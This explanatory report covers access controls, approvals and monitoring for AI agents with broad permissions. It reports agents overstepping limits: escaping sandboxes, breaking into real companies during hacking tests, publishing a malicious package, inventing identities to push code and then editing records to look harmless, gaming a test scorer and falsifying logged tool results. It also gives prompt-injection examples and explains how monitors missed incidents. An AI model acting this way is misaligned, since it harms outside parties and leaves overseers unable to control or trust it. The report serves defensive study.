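# Monitoring and access controls for AI agents with broad permissions, and the risk of unnoticed misbehaviour

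## What is an AI agent with broad permissions, and what counts as misbehaviour?

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools to take a series of actions towards a goal with little human direction. While a chatbot can answer questions about a database, an agent with the right password can search, change or delete it. Companies began using such agents in large numbers in late 2023, first in programming and customer support, and people now also let them send messages and spend money.

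An agent's permissions are everything its credentials and tools technically let it do, whether or not anyone meant them to. Permissions are broad when they go well beyond what the current task needs. Misbehaviour is any action outside what the agent's operator (the organisation running it) or its user authorised, whatever the cause.

Organisations have three main safeguards. Access controls limit the actions an agent can take. Logs record what it did. Monitors, which may be programs, other models or people, check its activity for misbehaviour. All three have to deal with small deviations as well as large ones. It is an open question whether deviations too minor for anyone to notice could add up to serious harm.

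### How an agent works

The model by itself only produces text. The software around it, called the harness or scaffolding, turns some of that text into actions. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness sends the model a prompt containing the user's request and a description of the available tools. The model returns either a final message or a request to use a tool, for instance to list the files in a folder. If it returns a tool request, the harness runs the tool, adds the result to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back. The cycle repeats until the model returns a final message.

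A single user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls. The agent's final message may be only one line ("I added the file you asked for"), while the changes that matter are those it made on the machine. An agent's trajectory is the full sequence of inputs, reasoning and actions in one task. It includes the chain of thought, which is the reasoning a model writes out before it acts or answers.

The model retains nothing between calls, so an agent's memory is stored text that the harness feeds back to the model. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, the documentation for its coding agent, explains that the harness loads notes from earlier sessions at the start and replaces a conversation with a summary when it grows too long for the model. Detailed instructions from early in the conversation can get lost, so a user who typed "leave the live database alone" at nine o'clock cannot be sure that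 instruction is still in the model's input at noon.

Agents can also hand part of a job to sub-agents, which work separately and return a summary. The main agent's instructions appear to a sub-agent where a user's message normally would. So, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, a task the main agent invented looks fully authorised to the sub-agent.

An agent also commonly works with its user's credentials, which are the passwords, keys and access tokens that get a request accepted by other systems. Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev (2026), in *Authority Is Not a String*, call the usual arrangement "ambient authority", meaning that naming a file or a server is enough to act on it. The harness holds the user's privileges, and the model chooses which files or servers to act on. Conventional security separates the party that proposes an action from the party that approves it.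 *AGENTCAP* (2026), a design for checking each tool call, is based on the observation that agents merge these two roles, often with credentials that stay valid for a whole session.

### A coding agent and its reach

Suppose a developer at an online shop asks a coding agent to fix a bug in the login page and put the fix live. The agent can read the repository (the shop's code and its history), run shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system), reach the internet and deploy to the live service. To do the job well, it only needs to run the tests, read the error, find and edit the faulty file, run the tests again and deploy, but its permissions allow it to do much more.

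| Permission | What the login repair needs | What else it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Read the repository | The login code and its tests | Reading every other file, including keys that someone left in one |
| Run shell commands | Running the tests | Deleting files, installing software, rewriting the project's history, searching the machine for more credentials |
| Reach the internet | Perhaps a page of documentation | Sending code or customer data to an outside site, or fetching and running a stranger's program |
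| Deploy to the live service | Releasing one tested change | Releasing untested changes, skipping a failed check, taking the shop offline |

Shell access is the broadest of these. Claude Code can run any command its user could, and unless someone restricts it, a single command can use the network, read secrets or alter the history. Some mistakes are also harder to undo than others. Anthropic's harness saves a copy of each file before an edit so the user can restore it, but it saves no such copy before a change to a remote database or a deployment.

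Broad permissions are common. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission checks, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). But in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), six cyber security agencies from five countries advise organisations never to give agents broad or unrestricted access.

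### What an agent can do and what it may do

An agent can have a tool without having permission to use it. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of a research agent that could write a valid order to a stockbroker but is not authorised to place one. *The Vulnerability With No CVE* (Salomon, Shaked and Noga, 2026), a position paper from a security company, distinguishes an agent's mandate, which is what it has authority to accomplish, from its effective authority, which is what it can cause given its combined tools, credentials and working restrictions.

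The mandate is harder to establish because nobody writes it out in full. An investigator has to piece it together from the user's request, work tickets, company policy and agreed exceptions. That evidence may support an action, contradict it or leave its status unknown. Salomon and colleagues would send the unknown cases to review rather than automatically count them as violations.

Salomon and colleagues describe three developers who had switched off approvals for their agents on machines that also held credentials for live databases. Two of the agents deleted tables from live systems. The deletions were authorised and did no harm, because these were scratch tables that the developers had just made and meant to rebuild. But nothing in the set-up could have distinguished a scratch table from a critical one before the command ran. The example is an anonymised illustration, and they make no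 claim from it about how common such set-ups are.

Ordinary software can also have more permissions than it needs. A nightly backup program may hold an administrator's password but only copy files, because its code contains no other instruction. The extra permissions go unused unless a programmer makes a mistake or an attacker finds a flaw. An agent, however, chooses its actions as it works, based on how it interprets the task and what it finds, and it changes course when something fails. If the shop's deployment fails, the agent could try to get around the problem with any permission it has not yet used, even without a bug or an attacker. Written instructions help steer the model, but they do not prevent it from using those permissions.

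In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how much depends on those instructions. They ran four coding agents about 7,500 times on harmless requests that an agent could complete without overstepping. When asked to tidy a folder, three of the four agents also deleted an old file holding the only copy of the live system's credentials. On matched scenarios, Claude Code overstepped in 0.0% of runs when the prompt spelled out what it was allowed to touch, and in 17.1% when the researchers removed only that passage. The harness also mattered. OpenHands, which stops to ask before continuing, overstepped in 0.2–4.5% of runs, compared with 5.4–27.7% for the other three products.

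These rates don't apply to everyday work, because the scenarios were chosen to expose misbehaviour. Qu and colleagues kept only scenarios that could separate a cautious agent from a reckless one, and *SNARE* (2026), which reports a rate of 19.51% on a related test, used scenarios built to draw out the behaviour. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (Lim and Neo, 2026) came closer to normal use. It took 100 real coding sessions, had a second model play the user for a few more exchanges, and scored how far the agent went beyond its mandate on a scale from 1 to 10. Three recent models averaged between 1.38 and 1.53, and roughly seven in ten continuations scored the minimum. When the agent's own credential failed and a colleague's was in a nearby file, the models misused the colleague's in 1 to 6 sessions out of 100. So most work stays in bounds even under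 mild temptation, but a few per cent is still a lot for an agent that works all day with access to a live database.

### Four causes of misbehaviour

Suppose the shop's agent deletes the firewall logs, which record who tried to connect to the shop's network. There could be four quite different explanations for that command.

It may be an honest error, with the agent mistaking the logs for leftovers from a test machine. Anthropic describes this kind of error as misjudging how far an action's effects will spread, as when an agent treats a shared resource as a private test copy.

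A user can also misuse an agent. In an example from the Australian Signals Directorate, an insider asks an update agent to install a security patch on all machines and also to clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both, and its permissions allow it to delete the logs even though the insider is not in the privileged IT group.

A third possibility is prompt injection, in which an outsider places text in material an agent reads to make it follow the outsider's instructions. *SoK*, a survey of attacks on agents (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026), describes a coding assistant that downloads a project whose README file, normally an introduction for human readers, includes a line telling the AI to fetch and run a program from the attacker's site. Security researchers call this the indirect form. In the direct form, the attacker types the instructions to the agent. The text need not look suspicious.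 Bouras and colleagues imagine test output containing an official-looking notice that a signing key has changed, with a replacement key that the attacker controls. An agent that follows the notice gives the attacker access to the shop's login system and may report the tests as fixed.

Finally, the agent may have chosen to delete the logs without being told to, because the disk was full, the deployment kept failing, and deleting them freed some space. Researchers call the milder version of this overeagerness, meaning that the agent pursues the user's goal by means the user would not have approved. One of Anthropic's internal agents, asked to set up read-only access to billing data, tried to use a role with full administrative control before Anthropic's automatic check stopped it. Overeagerness is hard to catch because the reasoning behind it contains nothing hostile and reads like competent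 problem-solving. In the most extreme version, the model has a goal that conflicts with its user's, which Anthropic said in March 2026 it was not then seeing in practice.

These categories overlap. Anthropic classifies as overeagerness a case in which an agent misread an instruction and deleted remote copies of code, but honest error would fit equally well. As Anthropic argues, the category matters little when blocking an action, because the harm is the same. It does matter afterwards, when someone has to decide whether to retrain a model, discipline an employee or look for an intruder.

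### Control incidents and near-misses

Whether an event officially counts as a control incident also depends on its cause. In October 2026, three US agencies, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, published voluntary practices, mainly for organisations that train and evaluate advanced agents. NIST's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) defines a control incident as an event in which one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the policies, controls or security measures an operator has set to define the task or maintain human oversight. The policies may be implicit, so the operator need not have written them down.

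The most important word is "uninstructed", which means that neither the operator nor any adversarial source directed the action. An agent that follows a prompt injection is therefore acting on instructions, and so is a model that responds to a hidden trigger someone deliberately built into it. NIST and its partners do not treat either kind of action as the primary cause of a control incident. The planted signing key would therefore be a cybersecurity incident at the shop, not a control incident. The agencies distinguish the two by whether the system is the source of the event, as in a control incident, or a system or its information is the target, as in a cybersecurity incident. One event can be both, as when an agent breaks into another company's computers unprompted. A control incident can also be unrelated to computer security, such as an unauthorised payment.

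A near-miss is an occurrence that did not become a control incident but carried a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of doing so. If the shop's agent decides by itself to skip a failed safety check and releases the change, that is a control incident, provided it is significant enough. If the release happens to fail for an unrelated reason, it is a near-miss. The scratch tables are harder to classify because the agents broke no instruction, yet under the same arrangement the company could as easily have lost a table it needed.

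A count of control incidents will therefore leave out much of what an operator would call misbehaviour, including everything an attacker directed. Nobody can classify an event from the damage alone. The deleted firewall logs look identical in all four cases, and only the agent's trajectory, if someone has kept it, shows where the idea to delete them came from.

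## What have agents done that nobody asked for, and who noticed?

Most of the well-documented cases of agents going beyond their instructions date from 2026, and companies published nearly all of them within about two months that summer. The accounts are detailed because the organisations had kept the agents' trajectories. The accounts also include enough information to calculate the detection delay, which is the time between an act of misbehaviour and someone responsible learning of it. In these cases it ranges from about a day to about seven months.

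### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other organisations. The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, in which a model has to turn a specified software flaw into a working attack. OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol, one of its commercial models, and a more persistent research model that it used only internally. To measure their full ability, it had switched off the filters that normally stop its models from hacking. Of the test's 898 tasks, 198 have never been solved by any model, probably because some are impossible.

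The agents worked in sandboxes, which are isolated computing environments, with no direct internet connection. But they could install software from an internal package store that they all shared.

OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 describes how agents began leaving notes for one another in this store and, on 8 July, reached the open internet from it. Three days later, some were taking data from Hugging Face. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, from METR and Redwood Research, which study the risks of advanced AI, spent six days at OpenAI going through the records. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they counted roughly 1,200 agents on the improvised message board, about 700 of which joined the attack.

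The agents were trying to cheat on the test. OpenAI says they were looking for the solutions. Wijk and colleagues think they were mainly trying to find out how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it, because many had already concluded that their tasks were impossible. The agents' reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as outside their task and joined in anyway.

Hugging Face was the first to notice the intrusion. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, the intrusion was picked up by a detection system that uses a language model to sort security alerts. The company shut the agents out on 13 July, about two days after they first took data. It could tell that an autonomous agent was responsible, but it couldn't tell whose agent it was.

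OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether its data was safe. On 19 July one of OpenAI's security tools flagged odd activity inside the company's own network. This activity came from later test runs and was not part of the break-in. While following it up, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere, and on 20 July the two companies worked out that they were probably investigating the same event.

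The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that at least a week passed before OpenAI realised its own models were responsible. That is correct but understates the delay, which was nine days from the first theft of Hugging Face's data and twelve from the agents' arrival on the internet, according to OpenAI's timeline.

OpenAI had noticed some of the agents' activity. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using an earlier message board and others reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security tool flagged scanning of the internal network. Responders traced it to ExploitGym and found the message board, but the on-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop. On 5 July, after the agents' traffic had knocked the package store offline, responders discovered that agents had taken administrator control of it. They rebuilt the store and blocked the weaknesses they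 knew about. Testing resumed on 7 July, and agents reached the internet again the next day.

Network tools that look for signs of hacking were running, and they raised the alerts in June and July. But OpenAI had used chain-of-thought monitoring mainly on internal coding work, not on research runs like these. In this kind of monitoring, a second model reads the agent's reasoning. OpenAI says the current version of this monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in, which seems likely given how openly the agents discussed their plans. But the responders in June already knew about the message board and let the test continue, so an earlier alert would have helped only if someone had acted on it.

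The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, took credentials for its live systems and copied four private code repositories. Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models and datasets, but it rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure, according to SANS, a security training organisation. SANS also reports that Hugging Face said the agents took no user data. This is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's statement that an agent downloaded a private 731 MB file from a user's account.

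### Four break-ins during Anthropic's tests

OpenAI made its disclosure on 21 July, and two days later Anthropic began searching its own records for similar incidents. It eventually found four, all in capture-the-flag exercises, where a model has to break into a fictional organisation's computer and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers the first three. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, and had not told them which systems were off limits. The models did have internet access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the exercises.

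- Claude Opus 4.7 couldn't find the hidden text, came across a real company with almost the same name as the fictional one, and attacked it in four separate runs. It took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In one run it apparently deleted a user's account. Its reasoning acknowledged that the company was real, but it treated the company as part of the exercise.
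- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public site from which most Python software comes. Fifteen outside systems installed the package in the hour or so that it was available. One of them leaked credentials, which the model used to enter a security company's live database.
- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the target was real, although it carried on in most of the reruns that Anthropic later made from the same point.
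- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable and tried eight times to abandon the task. The command for doing so didn't work. The model then took administrator control of an outsider's machine, changed its settings and read one person's personal information.

Nobody had noticed any of this at the time. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and identified the first three incidents on 24 July, about three months after the earliest took place in April. PyPI's automatic defences had removed the malicious package, but Anthropic learned of it only from its own search. Anthropic reached two of the three affected companies, and neither had detected the break-in.

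The Opus 4.6 incident took even longer to find. It happened in January, and Anthropic found it in August while gathering transcripts for METR to investigate. The first search had missed that entire batch of transcripts.

Anthropic also changed its mind about the cause. In July it described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models, which had received false information about their surroundings. In a fuller assessment in September, it concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that suited the task. The best evidence for this comes from an experiment in which Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of output from the PyPI run by itself. The copies judged 79% of the output to come from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly identified such evidence as real in its reasoning for only about 1%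 of its actions. So the model could recognise the real internet, but seldom did so during the run, when that would have meant stopping.

### The UK AI Security Institute's test series

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, also had an incident that month. Its staff were running 122 tests in which seven models tried to break into two simulated networks and find something like a protected piece of data. AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and it had switched off the developers' filters against hacking.

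AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs, between 25 and 28 July. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public project on GitHub, a code-sharing site. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press one maintainer to accept the code. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. An agent also left public messages offering to cooperate with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts and files it had left behind.

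In some runs, a mistake in AISI's prompt led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task without going out of bounds. Agents also misbehaved in runs where they had the right instructions, so the mistake doesn't explain all of the misbehaviour.

On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. Staff began reading the agent's activity within minutes and stopped every run within an hour, but the earliest actions had gone unnoticed for up to three days. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI has found no real-world harm as a result, though it admits that in several cases only a person's vigilance prevented harm.

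### A model that published its own results

OpenAI has also described misbehaviour outside a hacking test, by a model built to work alone for very long periods. A limited group inside the company had access to it. One of its tasks was the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told the model to post its results only on Slack, the company's messaging service, and a sandbox blocked access to outside sites. But the contest's instructions ask entrants to post on GitHub. The model followed those instead, spent an hour finding a way out of the sandbox and published its result on GitHub. Earlier models had given up when the sandbox blocked them.

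OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) credits limited, monitored use with revealing such problems, but doesn't say who or what spotted this one or how soon. OpenAI closed the post quickly, but other contestants had already seen the method. Six later record-setting entries cite it, including one from Claude Opus 4.7, which another company was testing on the same contest. The harm was slight, but OpenAI could not take the result back.

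After this and similar episodes, OpenAI paused access to the model. It turned the failures into new tests, trained the model to remember instructions better over long sessions, and gave users a clearer view of the model's actions. It also added a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions and can pause a session, because a series of acceptable-looking steps can lead to a result nobody would approve. OpenAI then replayed a small set of situations where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low-severity.

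Three of the misses illustrate what "low severity" covers. In one, the model started a second coding session with the approval checks switched off, which it had no need to do. In another, it looked through other live machines and tried unsuccessfully to enter some that belonged to other employees. In the third, it issued a command to kill every process it could on one machine, and the command had no effect only because it timed out. The third looks more like a near-miss, in the US agencies' sense, than a trivial fault.

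OpenAI gave no numbers for the replay, and the model may not have attempted the same actions the second time. The test is therefore evidence of an improvement, but it doesn't provide enough information to calculate the share of misbehaviour that the monitor flags. OpenAI restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention over the next several weeks. It published this account on 20 July, the same day it linked its agents to the Hugging Face break-in. One part of the company had a monitor that followed whole trajectories, but hundreds of agents in another part were apparently running with no monitor reading their reasoning.

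### A deleted business database

Accounts from ordinary business use tend to be shorter and harder to check. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs a community for software founders, wrote on the social network X that a coding agent from the company Replit had deleted the live database of an app he was building with it, including records on more than 1,200 executives. The agent was able to change the database, but Lemkin had told it to make no further changes without his permission.

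Lemkin found out himself by questioning the agent, apparently within a day. The agent told him he could not restore the data, but he could, so the lasting harm was small. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and announced that the company would separate customers' test databases from live ones. The agent's access had not distinguished between the two, as in Salomon and colleagues' scratch-table example.

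### What gave each case away

| Case | What revealed it | Detection delay |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face break-in | The victim's security system; at OpenAI, an alert about later, separate activity | About 2 days for Hugging Face, 9 for OpenAI |
| Anthropic's first three incidents | A search of old transcripts, prompted by OpenAI's disclosure | Up to about 3 months |
| Anthropic's fourth incident | Staff collecting transcripts for outside investigators | About 7 months |
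| AISI's test series | General security monitoring | Up to 3 days |
| OpenAI's long-running model | Limited, monitored internal use; no further details | Not published |
| Replit database | The user | Apparently within a day |

No monitor designed to watch AI agents revealed any of the break-ins. The automatic systems that did raise an alarm had detected side effects: network scanning, a service going down, unusual requests from an account, or traffic through Tor. Human intruders leave the same traces, and security teams have tools to detect them. But an agent that stays within its permissions may leave none. If the online shop's agent deletes the firewall logs with a valid password, the network traffic looks normal.

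Luck also played a large part. OpenAI's staff discovered their agents' role because different agents did something conspicuous six days after the break-in ended. Hugging Face might have traced the attack without that alert, since its own investigation had found OpenAI's server name, but nobody can say how long this would have taken.

Both companies have since tested whether their monitors would have caught these incidents. Anthropic found that its new live monitors, which can block an action, reliably caught the behaviour. The check built into its coding product would have stopped two of the three incidents Anthropic examined in depth. But a newer monitor that reads the model's reasoning afterwards missed the PyPI attack because, based on that reasoning, it treated the internet as simulated. OpenAI reports that its reviewing model would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each Hugging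 Face run the company tested. These results show that the transcripts contained warning signs, but they are weaker evidence that the monitors would catch the next incident, because the companies already knew what to look for.

### The incidents missing from the list

Any list of incidents has a selection problem because it includes only those that somebody noticed and chose to publish. Suppose 100 incidents happened in developers' tests and another 100 in customers' businesses, and 50 of the first group and two of the second became public. The list would then contain 50 incidents from tests and two from businesses, even though the same number happened in each.

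Anthropic's experience shows that incidents can go unnoticed until someone looks for them. It began its review only because OpenAI had disclosed an incident, and its first search missed one. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and had Claude read 9.2 million of them more closely. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. That is reassuring about break-ins over the internet, which the search was designed to find, but it would probably have missed an agent that misused something inside its own environment.

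Transcripts can be unreliable too. Wijk and colleagues studied roughly 1,300 transcripts and found that agents had falsified some of the recorded tool results in about 7% of them. All the examples they found were small tests, but they could not rule out that they had missed more sophisticated ones. OpenAI reports that none of the such attempts it observed affected the logs its monitors use. The two findings conflict unless they refer to different logs.

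Rates from these cases are hard to compare. Anthropic's first three incidents involved six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500, while AISI's figure is one run in 12. However, AISI counted attempts, whereas Anthropic counted successful break-ins. AISI also gave every agent internet access, while many of Anthropic's runs may have had no working connection.

Agents probably misbehave less often in ordinary sessions than in tests. Developers switch off safeguards for tests and sometimes set impossible tasks. Of the ExploitGym tasks that agents discussed on the message board, 93% have never been solved by any model. When OpenAI repeated the test with the instructions and software from its commercial products, attempts to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold.

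Developers are well placed to find incidents in their own tests because they hold the transcripts and can pay for a model to read millions of them. A small business whose agent has overstepped may have neither the records nor a reason to look. AISI says there is no clear indication of similar activity outside testing, but this is weak evidence that customers' agents behave better, because the people who have searched hardest were searching their own tests.

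Companies can decide what to publish, which introduces another bias. Meta too has said that its models broke into real systems during testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), but it disclosed this only after OpenAI had gone public. Wijk and colleagues, who are outside investigators, write that they knew a damaging report might discourage companies from inviting researchers in, and that this affected some of their judgement calls in drafting, though they stand by their conclusions.

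Small deviations are the most likely to be missing from lists of known incidents. A break-in has a victim who may complain, and a deleted database has an owner who will notice. But if an agent reads one more file than it needed to, or skips a check that would have passed anyway without reporting it, nobody has a reason to open the transcript.

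## What should an agent be allowed to do without asking?

An access control takes effect before an agent acts, so it works even against mistakes that nobody would have noticed. An organisation can block an action, allow it, or require approval from a person or another model. OpenAI's *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* recommended in December 2023 that companies restrict what agents can do and require human approval for high-stakes actions, and official guidance now recommends the same. People turn out to approve nearly everything, so the restrictions have worked better than human approval.

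### An identity for each agent

Many people give an agent their own login. NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post about common mistakes in giving agents access, says this destroys accountability. If someone uses the developer's login to delete the online shop's firewall logs, nobody can tell from the account whether it was the developer or the agent. The shop also can't revoke the agent's access without revoking the developer's. NIST wants each agent to have its own identifier, credentials and permissions, linked to the person or system that operates it.

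This work is at an early stage. In February, NIST's *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026) still listed as open questions how an organisation might identify agents and how they differ from other software. According to *Shaping the future of AI security*, a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells, the proposed demonstration project would cover agents inside a single organisation, which controls both the agents and the systems they use. Agents from outside are harder to identify, because a website may not be able to tell an agent from the customer whose password it is using. An agent that takes someone else's credentials, as OpenAI's did at Hugging Face, no longer acts under its own identity.

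### Least privilege and short-lived credentials

Least privilege is the rule that an agent gets only the access its current task needs. The computer scientists Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out the general principle in 1975, and added that a system should start with no access and grant what is necessary. *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (2026) points out that coding agents usually start with their user's full access instead, so someone has to remove what the agent doesn't need.

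*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) applies the rule at five levels: which tools the agent has, whether the current step needs a tool, what the agent may pass to it, how much data the tool returns, and what a sub-agent receives. For the login repair, the shop could provide a deployment tool that works only after the tests pass, releases only the login page, and returns no customer records.

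It can be hard to identify the minimum permissions an agent needs for a task. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) examined the permissions that Google and Microsoft publish for their services. In Microsoft Graph, which connects programs to Microsoft's office products, 30–33% of tasks had no single smallest set of permissions, compared with 3.2% for Google. For these tasks, several sets were sufficient and each allowed something the others didn't, so someone has to decide which unneeded access to accept. Risk ratings don't resolve that choice, since Microsoft gives the same rating to one permission that reaches 11 functions and another that reaches 355.

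Leaving the choice to the agent doesn't work well either. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a test of 544 scenarios in which 6 of 11 models picked a more powerful tool than they needed in over 30% of cases.

Permissions should also expire. Anyone who obtains a long-lived key can use it, and NIST notes that people often leave such keys in configuration files and logs. A short-lived credential might work for one hour, on one service, for one task, so if the agent leaks it, it soon stops working.

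Even within a task, an agent can keep access for too long. *Lingering Authority* (2026) gives the example of an agent that needs a second file for one step of a job. An ordinary sandbox would keep that file accessible for the whole run, while the paper's system, Portico, withdraws access when the step ends. The shop could do the same with permission to deploy, granting it when the tests pass and removing it after the release.

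### Isolation, network lists and spending limits

A sandbox's limits apply whatever commands the model issues. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex normally runs in a sandbox that the operating system enforces, with access to the current project but not the network. In such a sandbox, the shop's agent could not search the developer's laptop for other credentials.

If the agent does need the internet, the operator can list the permitted destinations. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes the company's internal policy, which allows expected sites, blocks some others and requires approval for unfamiliar ones. This would stop an agent from fetching an attacker's program from an unknown site. But an agent can also escape through a permitted destination, as the agents that broke into Hugging Face did through the one package store they were meant to use.

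Spending and rate limits reduce the damage from actions an agent is allowed to take. An agent that keeps renting servers by mistake can waste at most $50 a day if that is its spending limit. A rate limit gives people time to step in. Anthropic describes an internal agent that tried to kill processes on roughly 2,000 pods, which are small groups of running programs. An automatic check stopped it. Without that check, a limit of ten pods a minute would have spread the operation over more than three hours. Neither limit helps when a single action, such as deleting the only copy of a database, does all the harm.

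Two harmless permissions can also be dangerous together. *AgentGuardian* (Abaev, Klimov and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that exports sensitive data to a temporary file and then emails the file. Each action is normal for an office assistant. The remedy is to separate the permissions, so that no agent that reads or receives private data can send anything out. The shop's agent could test the login page with invented customers, so that it has no real records to leak.

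### How authority should narrow when agents delegate

When a user authorises an agent and the agent authorises a sub-agent, each should pass on no more than the next one needs. If U is the set of actions open to the user, A the set the agent receives and S the set the sub-agent receives, then S should lie within A, and A within U. Each grant should also expire no later than the one above it. In the login repair, the chain might look like this:

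| Who | Authority | Expires |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | The whole repository, the live service and the customer database | When the developer leaves the job |
| Main agent | Editing the login code, running tests, one deployment | When the repair is finished |
| Sub-agent looking up an error message | Reading two documentation sites | When it returns its answer |

Suppose an attacker has planted instructions on one of the documentation pages. With these permissions, the worst the sub-agent can do is return a bad answer. If it had inherited all of the developer's permissions, it could release the attacker's code or copy the customer database.

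A bad answer from a sub-agent is still a problem, because it goes to the main agent, which can deploy. Claude Code's auto mode, described below, therefore checks both the task the main agent delegates and the work the sub-agent returns. It first checks whether the user asked for the task, since the sub-agent cannot tell. When the sub-agent finishes, auto mode reviews everything it did and, if something looks wrong, attaches a warning for the main agent instead of discarding the result.

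Bouras and colleagues point out that many coding agents work under a single policy for the whole task, so two agents on the same task cannot have different authority. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) proposes that a planning agent issue a separate, limited grant to each specialist agent below it. NIST points to a draft standard called transaction tokens, which would carry the original authorisation from one system to the next so that each could check that the authority had narrowed.

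Authority can also widen when an agent has rights that its user lacks. The insider in the Australian Signals Directorate's example had no right to delete the firewall logs, but the update agent did. To prevent this, a system has to allow a request only if both the user and the agent have permission for it.

### What the coding agent could still do

Suppose the shop adopts all of these controls. The agent has its own identity, a credential that lasts an hour, access to one documentation site, permission to deploy once, and a sandbox containing only the login code. It can no longer read the customer database, rewrite the project's history or send code to a stranger.

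But it can still edit the login code, which determines who gets into the shop. It could remove a password check to make a failing test pass, or release a page that locks every customer out. Either action would use only permissions that the repair needs, and access controls don't check whether the new code is correct.

That leaves the developer to review the code. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) summarises earlier research in which developers found agents' unfamiliar code hard to review and sometimes accepted passing tests as evidence that it was right. In another experiment, people with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than those without one, but were more likely to believe it was secure.

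### Why people tire of approving

Anthropic and OpenAI, which have the best-documented approval systems, use different criteria to decide which actions need approval. Anthropic judges an action by its consequences, using an automatic check with more than twenty default rules. These cover actions that destroy or leak data, weaken security, rely on untrusted code or services, or bypass review and affect other people's work. OpenAI judges an action by where it takes place, so most actions inside the sandbox run without approval and anything that needs to leave it requires approval. A boundary is easier to enforce but is a less accurate guide to risk. For example, the agent needs approval to make a harmless web request but not to delete the project's own source files.

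Only 0.8% of actions were truly irreversible in an Anthropic study summarised in Darwin AI's *How much freedom do we give AI agents?*. If products required approval only for those, people would see few requests, but Claude Code's manual mode can present a developer with dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day.

Anthropic reported in August 2026 that users approve 97% of these requests. Most of the commands are probably safe, so the approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. Better evidence comes from an experiment with 1,053 professional testers, whom Anthropic hired through a research company. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The share was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

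Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers caught only six that it missed, so using both would have raised the total caught from 937 to 943 out of 1,053. The testers worked in a test environment, and an employee with a live database at stake might be more careful. But the testers' decline over a session fits older research in which people paid less attention to warnings the more often they saw them.

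Requests for permission are hard to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents mishandling files. In 80 of them, users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the request showed a command but not its effect. A request to run "python3 setup.py", for example, looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever the script contains.

People may supervise agents better when permission requests are written in plain language. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant for a day of email and travel. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading bank transactions. Participants who had to approve or block every action, with a plain description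 of each, blocked 60% of the unrequested ones. They did far better than Anthropic's testers, although their tasks were easier to understand and they had only 18 requests to review.

A second group wrote rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data, and blocked only about 40% of the unrequested actions. They had set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", and usually said yes when asked. For a third group, a model let routine actions through and referred the others to the participant. It referred all seven unrequested actions, but participants approved them 46% of the time. Even a perfect detector therefore does limited good if people can approve the actions it flags.

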